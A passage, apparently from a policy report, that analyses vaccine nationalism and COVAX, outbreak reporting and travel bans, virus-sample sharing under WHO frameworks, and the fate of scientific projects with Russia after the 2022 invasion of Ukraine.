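The Commission also tried to stop vaccines from reaching Britain without authorisation through Northern Ireland, since a protocol to the Brexit agreement lets goods move freely between Ireland and Northern Ireland. It moved to invoke Article 16 of the protocol, an escape clause for serious difficulties or diversion of trade, without consulting Dublin or London. Both objected, as did the main parties in Northern Ireland, and the Commission withdrew the plan the same evening. The mistake did lasting damage even though it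 stopped no vaccines, because British politicians who disliked the protocol could now cite the EU's own readiness to suspend it.

On March 4, Italy used the new authorisation system to block about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, which then had very few cases. The Commission did not object. By late March, the Commission had approved 380 requests covering about 43 million doses, and Italy's refusal was still the only one. The system therefore directly kept few doses in Europe, although it may have discouraged companies from promising exports.

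The United States kept nearly all its early doses without a formal export ban. Its vaccine contracts had priority status under the Defense Production Act, which it had also used to obtain masks. Suppliers had to fill these orders before others, including orders for the filters, bags and other materials that vaccine factories need. In April 2021, Poonawalla publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. Cooper and colleagues report a widespread perception that US policy held back production elsewhere, but do not estimate how many doses were lost. Priority contracts are harder for outsiders to monitor than export bans, since a supplier may just tell its foreign customers to wait.

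### How many lives unequal supply cost

Watson and colleagues modeled how the virus spread in 185 countries, excluding China, and fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level. They then simulated the first year of vaccination as if there had been no vaccines, and estimated that vaccines had prevented 19.8 million deaths. To estimate how many more deaths would have been prevented if countries had met the international vaccination targets, they sped up vaccination in the model for each country that had fallen short, so that it just reached the target.

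If every country in the donor-funded group had met COVAX's target of fully vaccinating 20% of its eligible population, another 156,900 people would have survived. More than half of them lived in low-income countries, where vaccines would have saved 45% more lives. If every country had reached the WHO's target of 40%, which 96 countries missed, the number of additional survivors would have been 599,300.

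These estimates depend heavily on uncertain death counts. In low-income countries, the estimated number of lives saved by vaccines is 180,300 when the model uses excess deaths, but only 20,380 when it uses officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The model also assumes that governments and the public would have behaved the same way with more or fewer vaccines. It gives more doses to poor countries without taking any from rich ones, so it estimates the harm from missing the targets, not the harm from dividing the actual supply unequally.

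*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) simulated 152 countries under several rules for sharing a fixed world supply of vaccine. If countries had pooled all doses from the start of 2021 and shared them in proportion to the number of people still unvaccinated in each country, there would have been 1.3 million fewer deaths by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones. Giving more weight to older people, who are a larger share of the population in rich countries, reduces these changes to a fall of 30% and a rise of 16%.

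Most of the benefit of sharing vaccines disappears if each country vaccinates everyone over 40 first, because few countries got that far before the middle of 2021. By then, many poor countries had already had large waves of infection.

The benefits are much larger if rich countries keep restrictions for longer because they have fewer vaccines. In the model, deaths worldwide then fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, and the Delta variant never emerges. This result should be treated with caution because the model ties new variants to the total number of infections, but their timing also depends partly on chance. The model also assumes that at least 80% of eligible people in every country would accept a vaccine and that health services could deliver it.

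Moore and colleagues conclude that sharing vaccines by need benefits everyone, but their figures support this only if rich countries accept longer restrictions. Bollyky and Bown describe vaccine allocation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country does better if all show restraint. That description may not fit if sharing means more deaths in rich countries, because sharing could then leave them worse off unless the wider gains in trade and disease control outweigh the harm. Countries without vaccines could do little to punish rich countries for refusing to share.

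### How far a government may favour its own people

Many people think a government may give some priority to its own citizens, who pay its taxes, obey its lockdowns, and usually have no other government to protect them. Peter Marks, a senior US health official, compared vaccines to the oxygen masks on an aeroplane, where passengers should put on their own before helping others. Bollyky and Bown replied that those masks drop throughout the cabin, not only in first class.

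The opposing view is that lives matter equally everywhere, so each dose should go where it prevents the most harm. In 2021, rich countries were vaccinating healthy young adults while nurses in poor countries went without. Even someone who accepts a duty to compatriots may doubt that it justifies this, because the young adults benefited so much less than the nurses would have.

In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues propose a compromise. They argue that a government may keep doses until COVID-19 deaths at home fall to about the level of a bad flu season, a risk that societies usually accept without emergency measures, but must share doses after that. This limits national priority, but each government would have to judge when it had reached the limit, and new variants or fading immunity would give it reasons to wait.

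Defenders of national purchasing also argue that it created much of the supply. The United States committed nearly $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work, and spent much of it while COVAX was still planning its strategy. Voters might not have supported such spending if their country had been promised only a proportional share. On this view, the models that hold supply fixed overstate the gains from sharing, because a sharing arrangement might have produced fewer doses. Moore and colleagues suggest that national purchasing could also have limited supply, since rich countries that already had enough vaccine had little incentive to expand production further.

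The argument that bilateral deals could expand supply is strongest for early spending on research and factories. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* accepts it for that stage, but finds that it no longer held once manufacturing became the bottleneck. An additional order then mainly moved the buyer up the queue. Several rich countries also obtained early doses without paying for much of the research. Emanuel and colleagues reject the claim that developing or funding a vaccine entitles a country to keep doses beyond the flu limit they propose.

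India's case is awkward for both sides. If paying for production earns priority, COVAX had a strong claim to the Serum Institute's doses, because Gavi had helped pay for the factories. But India was in a catastrophic wave, so under the flu standard it had a better reason to keep them than most rich countries had to keep theirs.

### What COVAX achieved and what reviewers proposed

COVAX's first shipment abroad reached Ghana on February 24, 2021, less than 80 days after rich countries began vaccinating. Poor countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. By the end of 2023, COVAX had supplied 74% of all doses delivered to low-income countries. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated, in work for Gavi that RTI International cites, that COVAX doses had prevented 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022.

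Much of this depended on donations, which the original plan had not included. Rich countries had ordered from several manufacturers in case some vaccines failed, and when most succeeded they had far too many doses. Donations made up about half of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. Some arrived close to their expiry date, and recipients refused them. The United States also arranged for COVAX to receive 500 million Pfizer doses, later raised to a billion, partly as gifts and partly as purchases. COVAX survived as an organisation and eventually did much of its job, but it failed in the first half of 2021, when doses would have saved the most lives.

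Cooper and colleagues recommend that the next scheme assume rich countries will again put themselves first. It should focus on countries that cannot buy vaccines for themselves, and it should have money it can risk from the start of an outbreak. Any contract should require manufacturers to disclose their delivery queues. The evaluators also want donation rules agreed in advance and more factories in poorer regions.

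Some critics wanted COVAX to support waiving vaccine patents. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* describes COVAX's neutrality on a waiver as one possible reason for the program's shortfall. The evaluators reply that a waiver would rarely have been enough, because other firms also needed the original manufacturer's know-how, and nearly all the capable firms were already making COVID-19 vaccines.

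Other proposals try to change what rich countries do. *The devil’s in the detail* points to the lack of any binding cap on bilateral deals. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 seeks to link vaccine supplies to the sharing of virus samples. In 2020, Bollyky and Bown proposed a treaty under which members would pay into a common fund and promise not to restrict vaccine exports to each other. The treaty would take effect only if enough producing countries joined. They argued that members could enforce it by withholding ingredients, since no country makes everything it needs. For example, one substance used in several vaccine candidates comes from a Chilean tree and is processed in Sweden.

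India's export halt is some evidence against relying on the threat of withholding vaccine ingredients. The Serum Institute needed imported materials, so India had something to lose from retaliation, but the government still kept the doses when its hospitals were full. Withholding ingredients would also have reduced the vaccine supply for everyone, including the countries trying to enforce the agreement.

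## Sharing virus samples and outbreak warnings

Unlike vaccine doses, outbreak warnings and virus samples can be shared without leaving the sender with less, because the sender keeps the information and laboratories can grow more virus from a sample. Even so, governments have delayed warnings and withheld samples. A warning often leads other countries to close their borders to the country that gave it, and a sample may help a company make a vaccine that the country of origin cannot afford.

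### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are the main international law on disease outbreaks. WHO members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, because the old version covered only a short list of named diseases. Each state must have an office to exchange urgent messages with the WHO. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event may be an international emergency. The government also has 24 hours to answer when the WHO asks it to verify a report.

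The 24 hours for notification start only once the government has assessed the event, so slow detection can delay a warning by weeks without the government missing the deadline. In 2026, Ebola spread in eastern Congo for several weeks before officials declared an outbreak on May 15, according to *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The WHO had heard of unexplained deaths there on May 5, but the national laboratory did not test the samples in which it found the virus until May 14 (*Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* (2026)).

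In late 2019, Packer, Halabi and colleagues surveyed the national reporting offices and got answers from 121 of them (*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 2021). Of these, 69% said they usually notified the WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% needed 48 to 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours, so at least 28% were routinely late by their own account, and the survey's categories don't show how many of the others met it. More than 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies. A third said that possible damage to tourism or trade affected how promptly they reported. Only 5% admitted that they had ever decided not to report an event, and one explained this as "maybe fear of its impact". Officials were describing their own offices, so the true rates of delay and non-reporting are probably higher.

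The Regulations also limit how other states may respond. When the WHO declares an international emergency, it issues non-binding recommendations on travel and trade. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that Article 43 lets a state go further only if scientific evidence supports the extra measure and no reasonably available alternative would restrict travel less. The state must notify the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot penalise it.

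### Travel bans after a warning

In August 2014, the WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, looked up the rules of 187 states in March and April 2015 and found that 58 of them (31%) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. These 43 included 10 of the 55 high-income countries (Australia and Canada among them) and 18 African countries, but only one European country, Romania.

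Some of the other measures could not have worked well. Eight countries asked travellers for a medical certificate showing that they did not have Ebola, but symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of illness.

South Africa had a similar experience with COVID-19. On November 24, 2021, it reported a new variant to the WHO, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions on November 26, the day the WHO named the variant Omicron. By November 28, the WHO knew of 56 countries with travel measures against Omicron. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples from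 November 19 and 23, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain dropped its restrictions on southern Africa in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries.

The same pattern occurred in 2026. The WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda an emergency on May 17. The next day, the United States announced a ban on travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan (Scientific American, *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads*, 2026). Jordan and Bahrain followed on May 19, and Canada and the Bahamas a week later. The Dutch airline KLM then cancelled its flights to Uganda because other countries' rules on people who had been there also applied to its crews (Sunday Times, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026).

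On a visit in June, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said Uganda had reported its Ebola outbreak openly (allAfrica's *Uganda*, 2026). Uganda ended the outbreak on August 27 after 20 confirmed cases (*National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, 2026). Tedros warned that travel bans could discourage countries from reporting honestly (The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026).

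Governments have some reason to impose travel bans when they know little about a new disease, because delaying its arrival by a few weeks may give hospitals time to prepare. Studies of past outbreaks find that travel restrictions can delay a disease but rarely stop it, and that the benefit fades unless a country also tests people and traces contacts. Congo's outbreak turned out to be very large, with more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by November 17, according to the WHO (2026).

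The case for a travel ban is weaker for Ebola than for COVID-19, because people infected with Ebola do not pass it on until they have symptoms. European countries mostly relied on monitoring returning travellers according to their exposure. PAHO (2026), the WHO's office for the Americas, adds that closed borders push travellers onto unofficial routes where nobody checks them, and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak.

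### What reporting costs and who gains

The country that reports an outbreak pays much of the cost, in lost visitors, trade and flights, while many of the people who benefit from the warning live elsewhere. A simple calculation identifies when a government that considers only its own interests would still report. Let c be the cost of foreign travel bans, and h the value to the country of foreign help and an earlier start on controlling the disease. Let p be the chance that the news gets out anyway, and k the extra damage to a government if the world learns that it hid an outbreak. Reporting is worth h − c, while silence costs p(c + k) on average. Reporting is therefore at least as good as silence when

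h + pk ≥ (1 − p)c.

Suppose c is 10, h is 2 and k is 5. The government then reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 53%. If other countries give it aid worth another 5 for reporting, the threshold falls to 20%. If they instead halve the cost of their bans, the threshold falls only to 30%, because milder bans also help a government that tried to hide an outbreak and failed. Protection therefore works better if other countries reserve it for those that report promptly.

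A legal duty by itself affects only k, the damage from exposure, and the Regulations impose no penalty for silence beyond embarrassment. Even so, the record suggests that a duty to report can work even if other states do not protect or pay those who report. South Africa faced flight bans in December 2020 after it reported the Beta variant, but it reported Omicron less than a year later. Uganda declared its Ebola outbreak in 2026 on the day it confirmed its first case.

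One likely reason is that neither country could have kept the secret for long. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong found Omicron at almost the same time as South Africa, and Congo announced its Ebola outbreak on the same day as Uganda. Discovery is much less likely when only one government can see the event, as may be the case with an accident involving an AI model.

A government can also lower the chance of discovering an outbreak by not looking for one. South Africa found Omicron quickly because it had a network of laboratories that routinely sequenced virus samples, and a government that expects only travel bans in return has less reason to pay for such a network. Foreign donors can fund one instead, but they may withdraw the money. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States cancelled about 80% of its overseas aid agency's global health awards, which ended the work of thousands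 of community health workers who watched for disease. American officials did not learn of the 2026 Ebola outbreak until it had crossed a border.

### How the coronavirus genome became public

Scientists can make an outbreak harder to hide by publishing what they know. On December 31, 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and a post on ProMED-mail, an email network that doctors and scientists use to share outbreak reports. They did not learn of it through a notification from China's reporting office. The WHO asked China for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, after the 24-hour limit.

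Also on January 3, China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the genome by January 2. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence on January 5 and alerted health officials, but the genome stayed unpublished for nearly another week.

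On January 11, Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney who worked with Zhang, posted the Shanghai sequence on a scientific discussion website with Zhang's consent. China officially shared sequences with the WHO on January 12, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the same day. By January 13, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled the design of a vaccine, using the published genome rather than a sample of the virus.

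The informal route was faster than the official one but unreliable. On December 28, Ren Lili, a virologist in Beijing, had sent a nearly identical sequence to GenBank, a public US government database. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no reply and never published it. The sequence might have been available two weeks earlier if anyone had followed up. Zhang's case also suggests that scientists who publish may suffer for it personally, just as countries that report outbreaks do.

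*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared WHO and ProMED-mail reports of the same outbreaks between 2003 and July 2009. Across 322 reports, ProMED-mail was ahead of the WHO by an average of 4.09 days. Its average lead was 4.96 days for bird flu and 2.26 days for the 2009 H1N1 swine flu, and individual results ranged from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. Some of this delay came from verification rather than from governments, because the WHO usually checks a report before publishing it, while ProMED-mail can post an unconfirmed one.

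The Regulations let the WHO take unofficial reports into account and then ask the government concerned for an explanation. This makes the informal networks more useful, because a rumour can lead to a request that the government has to answer within 24 hours. Scientists can send information over the internet, but virus samples have to travel through customs in refrigerated packages, so a government can stop them much more easily.

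### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. The strain rarely infected people, but scientists feared that it would evolve to spread between them. Indonesia reported 116 human cases from July 2005 to December 2007, more than any other country, and 81% of the patients died, according to *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018). For decades, countries had sent flu samples free of charge to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies.

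Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesia would have to buy at the market price if it could get any at all. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007), an official called the system an "unfair mechanism", because the world's factories could make far too little vaccine for everyone and poor countries had no guaranteed share.

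Critics thought Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, including its own people. Without fresh samples, foreign laboratories could not tell whether the virus was becoming more dangerous or whether vaccines in development still matched it. In April 2008, US health secretary Mike Leavitt accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister denied that the country wanted money and said it wanted a system that would give developing countries access to pandemic vaccines, perhaps through bulk purchases or lower prices for poorer buyers (Taipei Times (2008)).

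The two sides also disagreed about the law. The Regulations clearly require states to share information about an outbreak, but they do not explicitly mention virus samples. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), Indonesian health officials argued that a country has sovereignty over its biological materials. They presented the dispute as one between rich countries with advanced technology and poor agricultural ones.

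Indonesia promised to resume sharing virus samples after talks with the WHO in early 2007, and the WHO acknowledged that Indonesia had drawn attention to the needs of developing countries (UN News' *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples*). A meeting in Jakarta led to a second agreement, which a WHO official described as a balance between sharing viruses and helping developing countries benefit (UN News' *Indonesia, UN reach accord on bird flu virus samples and vaccine access*). But neither agreement secured any vaccine, and Leavitt was still complaining about missing samples a year later.

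The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened Indonesia's argument. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and the WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 poorer countries, mostly after the pandemic had peaked.

### The 2011 exchange of samples for vaccines

In May 2011, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which gives countries something definite in return for their samples. Countries still send samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO's laboratory network for free, but a company that wants material from the network must sign a contract with the WHO. A vaccine manufacturer chooses at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its vaccine output to the WHO as it is produced during a pandemic, reserving at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers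 in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, a share the WHO set at $28 million a year.

The contracts make sharing samples more valuable to a country (the equivalent of raising h in the calculation above). They also set the terms before a pandemic, when no company knows whose virus it will need and no government yet has voters demanding every dose. COVAX had to negotiate its contracts during the COVID-19 emergency, behind richer buyers.

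There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver. The contracts bind the companies but not the governments of the countries where they have factories, so an export ban like India's in 2021 could still hold back the WHO's doses even if the manufacturer wanted to send them. The framework also covers only flu, and it was written for physical samples. A company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may not need anything from the network, so it may not have to sign a contract.

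### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. Its Article 12 sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations and the rest at affordable prices. But members left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, and negotiators asked for more time on May 1, 2026 (WHO, 2026). Later that month, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, extended the talks by up to a year.

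The main dispute is over when a company that gets access to a pathogen should have to promise something in return. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would attach enforceable duties to pathogen access from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that such duties would slow early research, burden small companies and encourage scientists to get their data elsewhere. In *WHA79*, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries, blame the missed deadline largely on rich countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the moment of access.

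Negotiators have had two models to discuss since July 2026. Under the African countries' proposal, samples and raw data would stay with the countries or regions that supplied them, and users would have to accept binding terms to get access. The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several ways to get access. Both include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, which would let others trace a virus or sequence to its country of origin.

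Sequence data are the hardest part of the problem. Holding back samples gave Indonesia some leverage in 2007, but it would give a country less today if the genome were already on a public website. A strict system could therefore drive companies towards free data, while an open one would leave the countries that supply the data with little bargaining power. Pakistan's delegate argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and timely access to it, and added that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

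Talks in September made some progress on which laboratories and databases should take part but reached no consensus (Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*). The November round also ended without a finished annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated November 13, reports that members still aimed to complete it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Even if they succeed, the agreement will not take effect until 60 states have ratified it.

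## Scientific projects with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, it was working with Western governments on a space station, a fusion reactor, a Mars mission, particle physics and Arctic research. The invasion affected these projects very differently. Russia remained a partner in the space station and the fusion reactor. The European Space Agency (ESA) ended its partnership with Russia on the Mars mission within five months, while CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, let its agreement with Russia run until it expired in November 2024. The Arctic Council stopped meeting and later resumed part of its work.

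| Project | Legal basis and exit terms | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 1998 treaty; a partner can leave with one year's notice | Partner governments | Continues; crew exchanges extended to 2030 |
| ITER fusion reactor | Treaty in force since 2007; a member that leaves still owes its share of construction | Member governments | Russia stayed a member |
| ExoMars rover | Agreement between ESA and the Russian space agency | ESA's member states | ESA ended the partnership in July 2022 |
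| CERN and Russia | Five-year agreement; renews unless one side gives six months' notice | CERN Council | Ended November 30, 2024 |
| CERN and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research | Separate agreement | CERN Council, by a two-thirds vote to end it | Continues, without new projects |
| Arctic Council | 1996 political declaration; no exit clause | Seven Western members, later all eight | Working groups resumed, mostly in writing and online |

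### The space station

The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and European countries run the International Space Station together. Under the exit clause of their treaty (JAXA, *Article 28 Withdrawal*, 1998), any partner may leave with a year's written notice, and the others should try to agree on terms before it goes. If Canada leaves, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings and software needed to run the Canadian parts. The clause places no such duty on Russia, although the station depends more on Russian equipment than on Canadian.

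The Russian segment supplies the propulsion needed to raise the station's orbit, avoid debris and turn the station when spacecraft dock, according to NASA's *The International Space Station*. American gyroscopes control its orientation from day to day, but Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. American solar arrays send extra power to the Russian segment, and NASA satellites carry most communication with the ground. Crews train to repair only their own side's segment. NASA considers separating the two segments impractical because they have many physical connections and share software.

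This dependence was partly a choice. Michigan Public (2022) explains that relying on Russia for some functions saved NASA money, and that the programme kept Russian rocket scientists employed during the country's economic troubles in the 1990s.

After the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, hinted that Russia might end cooperation. Universe Today reported that he shared a Russian state news agency's video of the Russian modules detaching from the International Space Station. In July 2022, he told cosmonauts to stop using a European robotic arm on the station, in retaliation for the end of the ExoMars partnership. President Putin replaced him three days later, the same day that NASA and Roscosmos announced they would carry each other's crew members. Within a week, a cosmonaut and an Italian astronaut were working on the arm together. In 2023, Russia suspended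 the New START nuclear treaty but also committed to the station through 2028.

NASA and Roscosmos have since argued for months over what caused small air leaks in a Russian module of the space station and how to repair them. On June 5, 2026, one leak worsened from about one pound of air a day to two, and NASA ordered five crew members, including a Russian, into a docked spacecraft for roughly two hours in case they had to evacuate. Roscosmos said there was no immediate danger, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). The two agencies disagreed about the risk even though they depended on each other, but they kept working on the repair.

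In October 2026, Roscosmos announced an extension of the crew exchanges to 2030, according to Говорит Москва's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*. NASA confirmed it in November, Галкин reported in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026). NASA's reason was that the exchanges ensure that people who can maintain the station and do spacewalks are always on board. The head of Roscosmos expects the partners to bring the station down in 2031 or 2032, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

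### ExoMars and ITER

ExoMars also depended on Russia. ESA had built a rover, *Rosalind Franklin*, to search for signs of past life on Mars. Russia was providing the rocket, the landing platform and the small radioactive heaters to keep the rover from freezing. ESA had turned to Russia after NASA withdrew from the project in 2012 for budget reasons.

ESA and Russia were due to launch an ExoMars mission in September 2022. In March, ESA's member states agreed unanimously that they could not go ahead with Russia, and in July the agency formally ended the partnership. That November, the member states approved about €360 million to continue the mission with a European lander. NASA later agreed to provide the launch, braking engines and heaters, and ESA rescheduled the launch for 2028. However, an earlier ExoMars spacecraft carrying two Russian instruments kept operating in orbit around Mars.

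ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly finished components rather than money, so each member depends on parts made by the others. Russia's share of the construction cost is about 9%, and its contributions include superconducting cable and a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, nine months after the invasion.

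ITER's treaty also makes a quick break difficult. It has no procedure for expelling a member. Members other than the EU, which hosts the reactor, have been able to leave since 2017, but they must still pay their share of construction if they do. If Russia had left, it would have lost access to the results without saving that money. The other members would have had to find new suppliers of specialised parts for a project already years late for other reasons. Russia was still a full member in 2025.

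### CERN and the institute in Dubna

CERN had cooperated formally with Moscow since 1967, and the agreement in force in 2022 was due to expire in November 2024. Such agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before they expire, according to CERN (2023). The CERN Council, which represents the member states, suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion. In June 2022, it said it intended to let the agreement expire, and confirmed this in December 2023.

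CERN therefore had more than two years to prepare. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that experiments moved tasks and know-how to other institutions, and that about 90 scientists were able to stay by finding new affiliations in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN data for a year to finish their theses.

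Estimates of how many scientists were affected depend on the date and on who is counted. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, but several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN. In September 2024, a CERN spokesman said fewer than 500 would have to stop, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) puts the number at about 350 at the cut-off. Russians who work for institutions elsewhere can still take part.

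CERN and its partners also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia had paid towards running the experiments, and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. These sums are manageable for a laboratory with an annual budget of more than a billion francs.

CERN's agreement with JINR survived because too few countries voted to end it. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to terminate the agreement, according to T-invariant, an independent website about Russian science. Termination required two thirds, or 16. An earlier vote had also failed, reportedly because Germany abstained.

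CERN and JINR are continuing their existing joint projects, but they cannot start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved can participate. They have also cancelled joint conferences and withdrawn from each other's scientific committees (Meduza, 2024). CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that these restrictions remain in place. The agreement has survived, but it will cover less work as current projects finish and scientists retire.

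### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council brings together the eight countries with Arctic territory and organisations representing Indigenous peoples. It studies pollution, wildlife and climate change, and its founding declaration excludes military security. Members decide by consensus and have no treaty to withdraw from, which made it easy to stop taking part. In March 2022, the seven countries other than Russia stopped attending meetings, partly because Russia held the rotating chair and was due to host them.

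In June 2022, the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia resumed the projects that did not involve Russia, about 70 of some 130. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and that August all eight members agreed to let the working groups make decisions in writing. The working groups resumed online meetings in early 2024. At about the same time, Russia suspended its annual payments and said it would resume them once the Council was working fully with all its members. In May 2025, Norway passed the chair to Denmark for two years with the agreement of all eight members, but ministers had not resumed meeting.

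The main harm from stopping scientific projects with Russia was lost knowledge. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and huge areas of permafrost (permanently frozen ground). Most EU and NATO countries stopped projects with Russian institutions, which cut many foreign researchers off from their field sites. One researcher at a Swedish institute warned in The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024) that this hindered the study of ancient viruses emerging from the permafrost, a possible danger to every country.

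### Whether physical dependence protects cooperation

Dependence on a partner is not enough to keep a project going. Neither side can run the space station alone, which may explain why it survived, but Europe could not launch or land its rover without Russia either, and it still ended that partnership.

One difference is that a break would harm the station sooner than the rover. The station has people on board and continuously loses height, so a sudden split could endanger the crew and eventually destroy a working laboratory. The rover could be kept in storage, so a six-year delay was expensive and frustrating for the scientists but did not destroy it.

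The dependence also has to be mutual. Without the station, Russia would have had nowhere to send its cosmonauts, and the United States would have lost its only permanent outpost in orbit. In the repeated game described earlier, both would have faced a large loss in every later round. Europe had other possible suppliers for ExoMars, although switching took time and money. CERN could replace Russia's contributions even more easily. ITER falls between these cases, because other countries could probably make the Russian parts but would need years.

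The projects that continued also had stronger legal commitments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of other factors. The International Space Station and ITER have treaties between governments, while ExoMars relied on an agreement between two agencies. CERN's agreement had an expiry date, so its Council could end cooperation without breaking a promise. The law alone probably did not save the station, because either side could have left with a year's notice. Both governments also valued the station for its prestige.

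Habit and shared interest, as well as dependence, seem to sustain cooperation between the United States and Russia on the International Space Station. If dependence were the only reason to cooperate, cooperation should weaken as substitutes appear. SpaceX's Dragon cargo ships have raised the station's orbit several times since late 2024, making Russian propulsion less essential for that task, yet NASA and Roscosmos extended their crew exchanges in 2026. The evidence is only partial, because the United States has not replaced everything that the Russian segment does.

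Physical dependence has drawbacks as a safeguard. Each partner can use it to threaten the other, as Rogozin tried to do, and governments have to build it in years before a crisis. Current AI safety arrangements involve little physical dependence. AI security institutes that test models together can each continue alone if their partnership ends. Dependence on advanced chips is mostly one-sided, and the United States uses it to restrict China.

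### Joint publications after 2022

Scientists can write papers together without an agreement between their governments, and most Western countries did not ban individual collaboration with Russians. Studies of coauthored papers all find that Russia's links with the West have weakened, but they differ on how much of the decline the war caused.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used OpenAlex, a free index of research, to analyse about 1.5 million publications linked to Russian institutions between 2000 and 2023. Among scholars who had published in Russia before 2014 and listed only Russian institutions afterwards, western and northern Europe's share of international collaborations fell from 40.65% in 2013 to 34.99% in 2021 and 29.99% in 2023. The share fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year before the invasion and 2.5 points a year after it. The share for eastern and south-eastern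 Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.46% in 2013 to 12.62% in 2023.

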